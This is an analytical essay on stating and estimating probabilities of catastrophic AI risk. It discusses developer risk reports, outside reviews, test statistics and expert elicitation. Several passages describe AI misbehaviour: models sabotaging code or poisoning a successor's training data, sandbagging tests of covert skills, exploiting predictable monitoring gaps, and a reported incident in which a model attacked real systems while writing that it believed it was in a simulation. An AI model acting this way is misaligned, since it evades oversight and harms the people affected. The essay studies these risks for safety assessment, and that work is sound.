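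The thresholds for money are much closer together, differing by only a factor of 100 between SB 53 and the Delphi study. The Delphi study therefore sets a much lower bar for financial disasters, relative to deadly ones, than the law does. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms on their scale may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. As described, their scale also leaves a gap between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which begin at $100 billion, so an expert picturing a $50 billion loss had no obvious category for it.

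A definition with a lower threshold also doesn't always include every event that meets a higher one. If AI research gave one country overwhelming power over the others, global systems might be destabilised without any single incident that SB 53 would cover. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, however many people it harms. Conversely, a cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage could be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would hardly be one in the plain sense Anthropic uses. A time limit can matter as much as a death toll. If criminals used a model to kill ten people a month, the Future of Life Institute's bill would count the 120 deaths in a year as a catastrophe, but SB 53 would not, because no single incident was large enough.

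"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed definitions of the term and found no consensus. The definition used for the EU's Code of Practice allows that people might regain control, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues sorted scenarios by severity and by how hard they would be to stop. These ranged from a contained inconvenience to human extinction, and a probability of "loss of control" could refer to any of them.

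### Actions that raise the odds of a later catastrophe

Anthropic's sabotage rating refers to an event that could lead to a catastrophe indirectly. In February, the company defined sabotage as a model misusing its access inside an organisation in a way that "raises the risk of future catastrophic outcomes". For example, the model might hide a weakness in code for a later model to exploit, or poison the data used to train its successor. Neither act would kill anyone immediately, and a catastrophe might never follow.

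The example given of a large enough increase, a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, greatly affects the probability. If the chance of such sabotage is one in a thousand, and the chance of a catastrophe without it is one in a hundred, a 50% rise would bring the chance of a catastrophe to 1.5 in a hundred. The extra probability of catastrophe is then 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one in 200,000. Both figures describe the same danger, but the probability of the sabotage is 200 times the probability of a catastrophe caused by it.

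Anthropic's reports do not make clear which of these the staff were rating. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues wrote of actions that "substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes", which seems to require that a catastrophe actually happens. The February wording requires only that the actions raise the risk of one. If the staff judged the chance of sabotage, a reader who takes "very low" to mean the chance of a catastrophe will overestimate the danger, by a factor of 200 in the example above. If they judged the chance of a catastrophe, a reader who applies the phrase to sabotage will think sabotage much rarer than the staff do.

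A proportional threshold can also count a small increase in risk and miss a much larger one. If a catastrophe already has a one-in-ten chance, a model that raises that chance by a tenth adds one in a hundred but falls short of a 50% threshold. If the original chance is one in a million, a model that raises it by half adds only one in two million but meets the threshold. Stating the increase in percentage points, or giving the assumed original chance beside it, would avoid this.

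Indirect events are also very hard to verify afterwards. Suppose a catastrophe happened and investigators learned that sabotage had raised its chance by half. The chance that the sabotage caused it would be 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one in three. Without that information, they might never discover that the odds had changed.

### Over what period

TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* notes that engineers usually give a probability per unit of time, such as per year. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) defines risk, in its simplest form, as the probability that a system fails "in a given time frame". Anthropic's short ratings contain no time frame. Since the company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, a reader might take each rating to apply until the next report, or for the whole time the models are in use.

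If an event has the same probability p each year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, the chance is 0.01% in one year, about 0.3% in 30 years and about 1% in a century. For small probabilities, multiplying p by the number of years gives nearly the same result.

A constant yearly risk is a doubtful assumption for AI, because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. If the yearly risk starts at one in 10,000 and doubles every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 10%. Extending the first year's figure to the decade at a constant rate would give only 0.1%, even though that figure was correct for the first year.

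If a model could contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, the probability statement should give both the period in which the model might act and a separate, longer period in which the harm might follow. For example, a model might poison its successor's training data this month and contribute to a catastrophe five years later.

### Which models, and whose risk

Which models a rating covers matters because a developer has many and does not release all of them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models only if the company judges that these could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The company therefore has some say over what its own rating includes. Dates matter too. The August report appeared on 14 August but, as Mowshowitz notes, covered events only up to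 15 July. By the time it appeared, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Opus 5, so a reader could not assume that the new rating applied to the newest model. METR's reviewers described the February rating for automated research more clearly when they tied it to "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model".

Marginal and absolute risk can differ greatly even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose ten developers each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The absolute risk over ten years, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If one developer shut down, this would fall to about 8.6%, so that developer's marginal risk over the decade is about 0.9 percentage points.

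Independence is a strong assumption. If all ten developers shared the same flaw and would fail together, the ten-year chance would be only about 1%, but closing one of them would not reduce it. Similarly, if a terrorist could get equally useful help with a weapon from any of ten models, withdrawing one would change almost nothing. All ten developers could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero even if the total risk were 5%. Reporting only marginal risk would then be dangerous, because nobody would appear responsible for the total.

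Anthropic guards against this by assessing both, but its absolute risk is hypothetical. The February report describes it as the level of risk if all developers "had models and practices similar to ours". The actual risk from the industry could be higher if other companies are less careful, or lower if their models are weaker. Estimating the actual risk would require a separate assessment that accounts for other developers' models and practices.

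### Assumptions about safeguards

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished a hazard, which is a source of danger, from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is much greater in a rowing boat than on the *Queen Elizabeth*. They added that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on which safeguards the writer assumes are in place. In February, Anthropic's single rating for known chemical and biological weapons covered two groups of models. Claude Opus 4.6 had filters that checked exchanges in real time, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 relied on its training to refuse harmful requests and on a channel for reporting weaknesses. The August report, on Mowshowitz's account, counts only "unmitigated" harm, meaning harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. Experts surveyed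 by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations added no new AI safeguards, but put only five risks above 10% if organisations adopted practical ones.

A writer also has to decide whether the probability assumes that safeguards work as designed or reflects how they actually run. Suppose the yearly risk is one in 10,000 with working filters and one in 100 without them, and there is a 5% chance that the filters are not working. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about one in 1,700, nearly six times the risk with working filters. When Anthropic amended its April 2026 risk update, it also clarified that its staff had tested one key component of the monitoring system against attack, not the full system. Readers of the original text could easily have assumed that the safeguard had passed a more thorough test.

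### Repairing a vague definition

The system card of September 2026 provides a sentence to work on. On misalignment, Anthropic assessed "the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". The sentence gives the direction of the change but leaves all five things open, although readers can find some of them in the August report. A repaired version might read as follows, with p standing for the probability:

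> We estimate a probability of p that, between 1 September 2026 and 31 August 2027, a model we have released or use internally will act against our intentions and thereby cause an event that kills at least a million people within five years of the action. We count only events that would not have happened without our models, given what other developers' models can do. We assume that our monitoring and filters work as well as they did on 1 September, including the gaps we know about.

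This describes marginal risk, and a second sentence could give the figure if every developer behaved the same way. The indirect event needs a separate estimate of the probability that a model raises the chance of such an event by at least half, and the assumed original chance should appear beside that estimate.

The revised wording still requires judgement, since people may disagree about whether an event would have happened anyway. But two people with the full records in 2032 would at least be arguing about a definite question, which they would not be if the wording were only "catastrophic harm". The threshold of a million deaths, taken from the Delphi study, is also a choice, and it excludes an outbreak that kills 900,000 people. Adding a second probability for events that kill more than 50 people would include that outbreak and give readers two points on the risk curve.

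## How small a probability the evidence can support

The repaired sentence about misalignment still has a p where a number should go. To estimate p, a developer can test the model many times, or work out what would have to go wrong and how likely each step is. Both methods can support small probabilities, but usually not one as small as one in a million.

### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose a developer runs a model 100,000 times in situations where it could do something disastrous, and it never does. If the runs are independent and each has probability p of disaster, the chance of no disasters in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on p at the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This 95% upper bound of about 3/n after n trials with no events is called the rule of three.

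After 100,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the disaster rate is 3 in 100,000. People might run a popular model a billion times, and the test record is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 disasters over that many runs. To bring the bound down to one disaster in a billion runs, the developer would need three billion clean runs. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the developer needs other evidence to say so.

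Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about software in 1993, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Aircraft designers were aiming for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours, and testing one copy of a program for that long would take 114,000 years. They also calculated how much confidence a failure-free record should give someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another x hours without one is t/(t + x). A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. By the same formula, 100,000 clean runs of an AI model give a one-in-10,000 chance that the next billion will also be clean. Anyone more confident than that must already have had strong reasons to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini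 considered the usual reasons, such as careful development and success with similar systems, and did not think they could justify that much extra confidence.

AI developers can at least run many copies of a model at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts (records of what models did in tests and training) for cases in which a model had broken into real outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents staff already knew about and no others as severe. With four events instead of none, the 3 in the rule becomes about 9, which gives an upper bound of about 19 incidents per billion transcripts.

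That bound assumes the search would have caught every incident. It found all four known incidents, but a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a whole set of them, including the one with the fourth incident. That incident happened in January, and staff found it in August.

The bound also depends on which runs count as trials. Fewer than 2% of the 481 million transcripts went on to the second stage, so most of them probably gave the model no chance to break into anything. Four incidents among all 481 million give a rate of one in 120 million. The earlier search covered only cybersecurity tests in which the model might have had internet access, and its three incidents give a rate of one in 47,000. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, the model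 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Each rate is correct for its own situation, but none can be applied to ordinary use without knowing how often the model meets that situation there.

Testing works well for common problems. Forty-three runs were plenty to find a behaviour that occurred one time in five, but rare behaviour may need a rare trigger. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that current techniques look for inputs that make a model behave catastrophically, and there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. The rule of three also assumes that test inputs are a random sample of what the model will meet in use. This assumption can fail because attackers choose inputs to make the model misbehave, and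 because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

### Multiplying the parts

Nobody can run enough tests to establish a probability as small as one in a million, so engineers usually calculate very small probabilities from larger ones. In a fault tree, they put the disaster at the top and work down through the events that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities when several events must all happen, and add them when any one event would be enough, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small. Suppose a reactor overheats only if its main pump and its backup pump both fail, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed. Multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail.

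Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent. If both pumps draw power from the same cable, and the cable fails one time in 10,000, the reactor's risk is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. Engineers often allow for such shared causes by assuming that a fixed percentage of failures disable both machines at once. If that share is 5%, both pumps fail together about one time in 20,000.

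Multiplying two probabilities can understate a risk when one depends on the other. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-100 chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and that monitoring misses one harmful action in 100. Multiplying these gives a one-in-10,000 chance that the model has such an aim and a given harmful action goes undetected. But the developer measured the monitoring on ordinary models, which made little effort to avoid it. If a model with a hidden aim got past the monitor half the time, the chance would be one in 200. The probability of A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B *given A*, and people tend to get the second factor wrong.

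NASA's managers made a much larger error with the Space Shuttle. They put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at about one in 100,000 per flight. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, and wrote an appendix on the Shuttle's reliability for its report. He found that working engineers put the risk at about one in 100. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of failure at one in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at one in 300, and management at one in 100,000. One study Feynman cited counted 121 failures in about 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or roughly one in 25. He thought great care might bring the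 failure rate below one in 100, but that one in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

Challenger's last flight was the Shuttle's 25th. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk per flight at one in eight after 24 safe flights, so the record was too short to distinguish the engineers' figure from the managers'. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used what they had learned in 30 years of flying to re-estimate the risk at about one in 12 for the first flight and one in 90 for the last ones. A vehicle with a one-in-12 risk per flight has about a 12% chance of surviving 24 flights, so NASA had been lucky, but not extraordinarily so. In total, it lost two vehicles in 135 flights.

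In the Challenger accident, a single cause affected both a part and its backup. Each joint in the booster rockets had two rubber rings to keep hot gas in, the second as a backup for the first. The launch was on an unusually cold morning, and the cold stiffened both rings.

The engineers did not have much better data than the managers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public assessment of AI risk, notes that the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, and that people who manage risks often have to base their probabilities on experts' qualitative judgements. By NASA's later estimate, the engineers underestimated the risk of the first flight by a factor of eight, and the managers by a factor of more than 8,000.

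### Anthropic's August 2026 argument

Anthropic's staff also combined several factors in their August 2026 estimate of misalignment risk, but they described the factors in words. They defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that safeguards fail to prevent. They set aside misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model, and harm outside their eight pathways, arguing that the risk from each was low.

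They divided the remaining risk into three types. Known misalignment is the kind that staff have reason to believe exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a broad range of inputs without staff having noticed it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Each type contributes

probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm unmitigated.

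The table gives the ratings for each factor.

| Type of misalignment | Probability of occurrence | Expected harm | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen it | Low | Low (harm is "likely to be mitigated") |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low (harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated") |
| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate rating | Low | Low (harm is "likely to be mitigated") |

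Two careful readers could put very different numbers into the row for pervasive misalignment. One might take "very low" to mean 0.1% and "somewhat low" to mean 30%, which gives 0.03%. The other might take them to mean 5% and 50%, which gives 2.5%, about 80 times as much. Both readings are reasonable, since many people would call a 5% chance of rain very low, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" suggests little more than an even chance. If the catastrophe were expected to kill a million people, the first reader would calculate 300 expected deaths and the second 25,000.

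Mowshowitz objected that the formula is an accounting identity, which is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure the factors. That is fair, but splitting up the risk does let people see where they disagree. Mowshowitz accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, given Anthropic's definitions, but rejects the claim that its harm would probably be mitigated. If such misalignment exists, he argues, staff have failed to detect it and so are unlikely to have prevented its harm. The claim he rejects repeats the mistake in the monitoring example above. Staff need the fraction unmitigated *given* that their checks have already failed, which is probably much higher than the usual fraction. They did take some account of this, which may be why they wrote "somewhat likely" here and "likely" for the other types.

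Verbal ratings also make an error in addition harder to notice. Staff thought their arguments probably still supported "very low" for misalignment as a whole, and chose "low" because of their uncertainty. But they had rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and Mowshowitz pointed out that this sets a minimum for the total, since the total includes that risk. The inconsistency would have been obvious if they had put that risk at one in 1,000 and the total at one in 100,000.

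### Why so much depends on covert capabilities

Staff's first claim was "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that people use to evaluate and control a model. The claim is not a factor in the formula, but it supports several of the ratings there. For example, staff argued that severe pervasive misalignment was very unlikely partly because they had not seen it in earlier models or in their tests of the new ones. Not seeing it is good evidence only if they would have seen it had it existed.

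Suppose staff start with a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned and run four checks, each of which misses severe misalignment 30% of the time. A well-behaved model always passes. If the misses are independent, a misaligned model passes all four checks only 0.8% of the time, so four clean results lower the chance of misalignment to about one in 1,100. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide well enough to pass any check. Four clean results then leave a chance of about 1.2%, which is 13 times the earlier figure, and a hundred more checks would lower it only to about 1.1%. To lower the estimate much further, staff need to learn whether the model can hide.

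This is also a problem for the four weaker claims that staff combined to reach a judgment of "very unlikely", because strong covert capabilities could undermine several of them at once. Staff acknowledged that many of their other claims would fail if their claim about covert capabilities were false.

Their evidence was that models did badly in tests of covert skills. The models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of what they wrote, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving only on chosen occasions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he notes that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose. Staff acknowledged in their list of limitations that covert capabilities might be stronger than they believed.

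One of the cybersecurity incidents gives a further reason for caution about written reasoning. Mythos 5 worked hard to publish a harmful package on PyPI, a public site where Python programmers get much of the code they reuse. Anthropic reported that the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet and its actions were consistent with knowing this. Staff then altered the transcript to make the situation clearer, and the model still attacked. This does not amount to hiding a plan, but a monitor who read only the model's reasoning could have been misled.

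The same issue affects the case for mitigation. Staff argued that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that many of these would take place in monitored settings, so staff would notice at least one and stop the harm. If monitoring catches one attempt in ten, the chance of catching at least one of 30 independent attempts is about 96%. But staff acknowledged that their monitoring leaves gaps that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict. If a model made all 30 attempts through the same gap, they would not be independent, and the chance of catching at least one would be no higher than for a single attempt.

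It can also take a long time to notice an incident. US Representative Casar's office pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then disclosed, from April 2026, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

### Putting numbers in place of the words

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues proposed a quantitative method for such estimates in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They write out a scenario and break it into quantities that someone could estimate. They then estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of what a model can do, such as benchmark scores, and judge how a given score would change each quantity. Finally, they combine the quantities into a statement of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual losses".

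In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year to lock up a company's data for ransom, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected loss is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $100 million a year. If experts judge that a model with a certain score would raise the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $150 million, so the model adds $50 million. A critic who thinks the success rate would reach 4% can change that one number and get an added loss of $100 million, which would not be possible if the factors were rated only as "low" or "somewhat low".

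The method depends on having a baseline, which is easier to get for misuse than for misalignment. There are records of how often attacks on companies succeeded before criminals had AI, but none of how often highly capable models turn out to have hidden aims, so the number for that would be a judgement. Using numbers does not remove shared assumptions either. If every estimate relies on the same benchmark, and models have seen its questions in training, all the results will be wrong in the same direction. But the numerical version would at least have made it clear that adding a "low" probability to a "very low" one cannot give a "very low" total.

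### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe how a calculation can fail: the underlying theory may be flawed, the model of the problem may be wrong, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. They let X be the disaster and A the proposition that the argument is sound, and write

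P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A), the figure the expert calculated, is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed. The engineer who doubted the dam's drawings was using the same formula.

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind the calculation is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 100. The overall risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. If the developer improved the calculation and got one in a billion, the overall risk would still be about one in 10,000, because the second term would not change.

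The table gives the overall probability for a calculated risk of one in a million under other assumptions.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | If the risk is then 1 in 100 | If the risk is then 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 910,000 |

A developer can therefore defend a figure of about one in a million only if the argument for it is very unlikely to be flawed, or if a flaw would add little risk. If the risk is one in 100 when the argument fails, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in 10,000. Few people could honestly claim that for a long argument about a new technology, especially one that includes judgements such as "somewhat unlikely".

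Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people had feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have published no probability for this, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, once mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that the safety argument was wrong, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster in that case, the overall risk would be about 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times Mangano's figure.

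The formula does not prove that the collider was dangerous, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion and P(X|not A) might be extremely small for reasons unrelated to the argument. P(X|not A) is hard to estimate because it represents what people should believe about a risk after discarding their best analysis of it. Critics could also misuse the formula to oppose almost any activity by imagining a flaw and a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* responds to a similar worry, that tiny probabilities of huge harms would forbid nearly everything, by arguing that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply is reasonable for AI as a whole but less clearly applies to a single model from a single company.

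A second argument that would hold even if the first failed can support a smaller figure. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If the risk in that case is one in 100, it adds one in a million to the total. A second argument that depends on the same claim about covert capabilities would lower the figure much less.

### Eleven months without filters

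Anthropic's February rating for known chemical and biological weapons is a real example of a flawed argument, because it relied on filters that were not running on the platforms contractors use to give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges while the filters were not running, according to The Next Web's coverage of the August report. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the least sophisticated attackers.

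A single setting, meant only for internal use, had turned off both the filters and the logging that could have revealed they were off. The February analysis had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. More careful estimates of how often the filters failed would not have helped, because they would have covered only the places where the filters were running.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, staff had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk,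 partly because most of the conversations were short.

The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% for thirty clean transcripts, so up to about three dozen of the roughly 380 red-teaming transcripts could have been something worse. That matters because Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The staff's conclusion still seems the most likely, since few people would take a contracting job to build a weapon. But it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations and on the sample having been large enough.

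Anthropic then revised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In Ord and colleagues' formula, the staff had raised P(not A). Even after a gap is fixed, its discovery is evidence about how many others there might be. If the chance of a serious unknown flaw rose from 1% to 5%, and the risk in that case was one in 100, the overall probability would rise from about one in 10,000 to one in 2,000, even though the filters were now running.

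Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to other models. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, without the filters that block biological misuse. Staff cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

### Agreeing with a rating but not with the argument

METR's reviews are the main outside check on these arguments, and METR has repeatedly endorsed a rating while criticising the case for it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 with access to the unredacted text. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most with Anthropic's tests for misalignment, which it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened.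 It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more.

The reviewers also wrote that they would have been less confident in their agreement if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence does not depend on Anthropic's tests, so it would still count if those tests were flawed. In the formula, it lowers P(X|not A). But it mainly rules out frequent, visible harm. A model that hid a weakness in some code for a later model to exploit would also have gone weeks without a major incident.

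In their updated review of the February section on automated research, METR's reviewers graded Anthropic's claims separately for the rigour of the analysis and the adequacy of the information. They criticised the staff survey Anthropic used as evidence, including its sample size and how it framed its questions. They reserved their worst grade, "critical", for problems serious enough to make them significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion, and did not give it to any claim. So they could think the report failed to support its rating without thinking the rating was wrong.

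The reviews of the August report had a similar outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR's October review of the misalignment section questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues described that review as "relatively lightweight". METR had much more access when it reviewed automated research, but outsiders could not see most of what it had learned. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The evaluators could state their overall conclusions about risk freely, but much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret it.

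A reader who cannot see the evidence has to decide how much to trust METR's judgement. METR's agreement with Anthropic should count for more where the reviewers had evidence of their own, as with the weeks of public use, and for less where they had only Anthropic's report. If both groups wrongly believed that the models could not hide their misbehaviour, their agreement would not have reduced the risk.

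## Collecting and combining expert estimates

METR and Anthropic agreed on a phrase but had no number to compare, because Anthropic's staff found the probabilities for automated research "difficult to assess" and had no consensus on a specific likelihood. Anthropic also published no figure in October 2025 because it lacked consensus. Nuclear engineers and volcanologists rarely agree on a number either, but they have procedures for producing one without agreement. Expert elicitation is a structured way of obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge, and pooling combines several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule.

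### From choosing experts to a second estimate

Suppose Anthropic wanted a value for p in the repaired sentence about misalignment. The organisers would first have to decide whom to ask, and seniority is a poor guide. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues gave specialists test questions in their own fields and found that experience and reputation did little to predict who answered well. It matters more that the experts know different things. If the errors in any two colleagues' estimates have a correlation of 0.6, the average of five estimates still has 68% of the error variance of a single estimate, and the average of a hundred has 60%, so the other 95 colleagues add little. A few outsiders with evidence of their own, such as security testers or people who study how models deceive, would probably help more.

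The organisers then train the experts. They define the event precisely, then set practice questions and show the answers so that overconfident experts learn that they are overconfident. In a large US forecasting tournament, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over the following year. The tournament's questions concerned ordinary political events, and nobody knows how much such training helps with one-in-a-million events.

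Each expert then makes a first estimate in private, because hearing a colleague's opinion, especially the chief scientist's, can sway it. People tend to drift towards any number they have just heard, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 for those who saw the 10 and 45 for those who saw the 65.

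One widely used procedure is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Victoria Hemming and colleagues set out in a 2018 guide. For each probability, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and then a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to put the limits too close to it.

After the first round, a facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the group discusses the reasons for them. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence that only some of them had and to reveal whether they were answering different questions. For example, an expert who said one in ten may have been counting any act of sabotage that raises the risk of a catastrophe, while one who said one in 100,000 was counting only actual catastrophes. Everyone then makes a second estimate, again in private, so that nobody has to give way to a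 manager or defend an earlier answer in front of colleagues. The organisers pool the second estimates.

Murray and colleagues follow the IDEA protocol in their method for modelling AI risk. Their experts estimate each step of a scenario, such as the chance that an attacker gets past a particular defence, and give a most likely value with an interval around it. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the resulting distributions to build a distribution for the total risk. Few people know both AI and a field such as bank security well, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts. That may work for cybercrime, where records exist to check against, but it would be poorly suited to estimating the risk from language models themselves. Ten copies of one model would also make much the same errors.

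### Weighting experts by their test answers

Analysts can weight all experts' estimates equally or give more weight to experts who have shown that they are good at making such estimates. The best-known method for weighting by performance is Roger Cooke's, usually called the classical model. Analysts have used it to assess the risks of nuclear accidents and of the volcano on Montserrat.

Alongside the real questions, the experts answer a set of test questions to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value, which means, for example, believing there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest of the three. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, the truth should fall in the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If p₁ to p₄ are these proportions and s₁ to s₄ are the proportions in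 which the truth actually fell, the expert's calibration score after N questions is

C = the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With 20 questions, the truth should ideally fall in the four bins 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. If one expert's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, C is about 0.62. If another's are 5, 5, 5 and 5, half the answers lie outside a range that should miss only one in ten, and C is about 0.00014.

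The second score, information, is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. A range of ten to a billion inhabitants for a city will contain the true number but is too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is calibration times information, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff. In the example, the overconfident expert would need ranges more than 4,000 times as informative to earn the same weight, so in practice the model discards that expert. Many classical-model studies end up relying on a few experts out of a dozen.

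Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies that used Cooke's classical model. They weighted the experts by their answers to some of the test questions and checked the pooled estimates on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies because it gave narrower ranges. The performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. A smaller comparison by Robert Clemen in 2008 had found no clear advantage for performance weighting.

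For most purposes, a much narrower range justifies a small loss of calibration. This trade is harder to justify for a catastrophe, where the main danger is that the truth lies outside the range. The test questions are also a problem, because someone can be excellent at answering them and know nothing about hidden aims in a model, and no test question has a catastrophe as its answer. Developers can easily find questions about ordinary counts. For example, before Anthropic's staff scanned 481 million transcripts, they could have asked each expert how many the first scan would flag (the answer was 9.2 million). Weights based on such questions are probably most useful for the ordinary steps of a scenario, such as how often a filter fails. For the final judgement, equal weights are easier to defend, though test scores are still worth publishing beside the estimates.

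### Pooling five estimates

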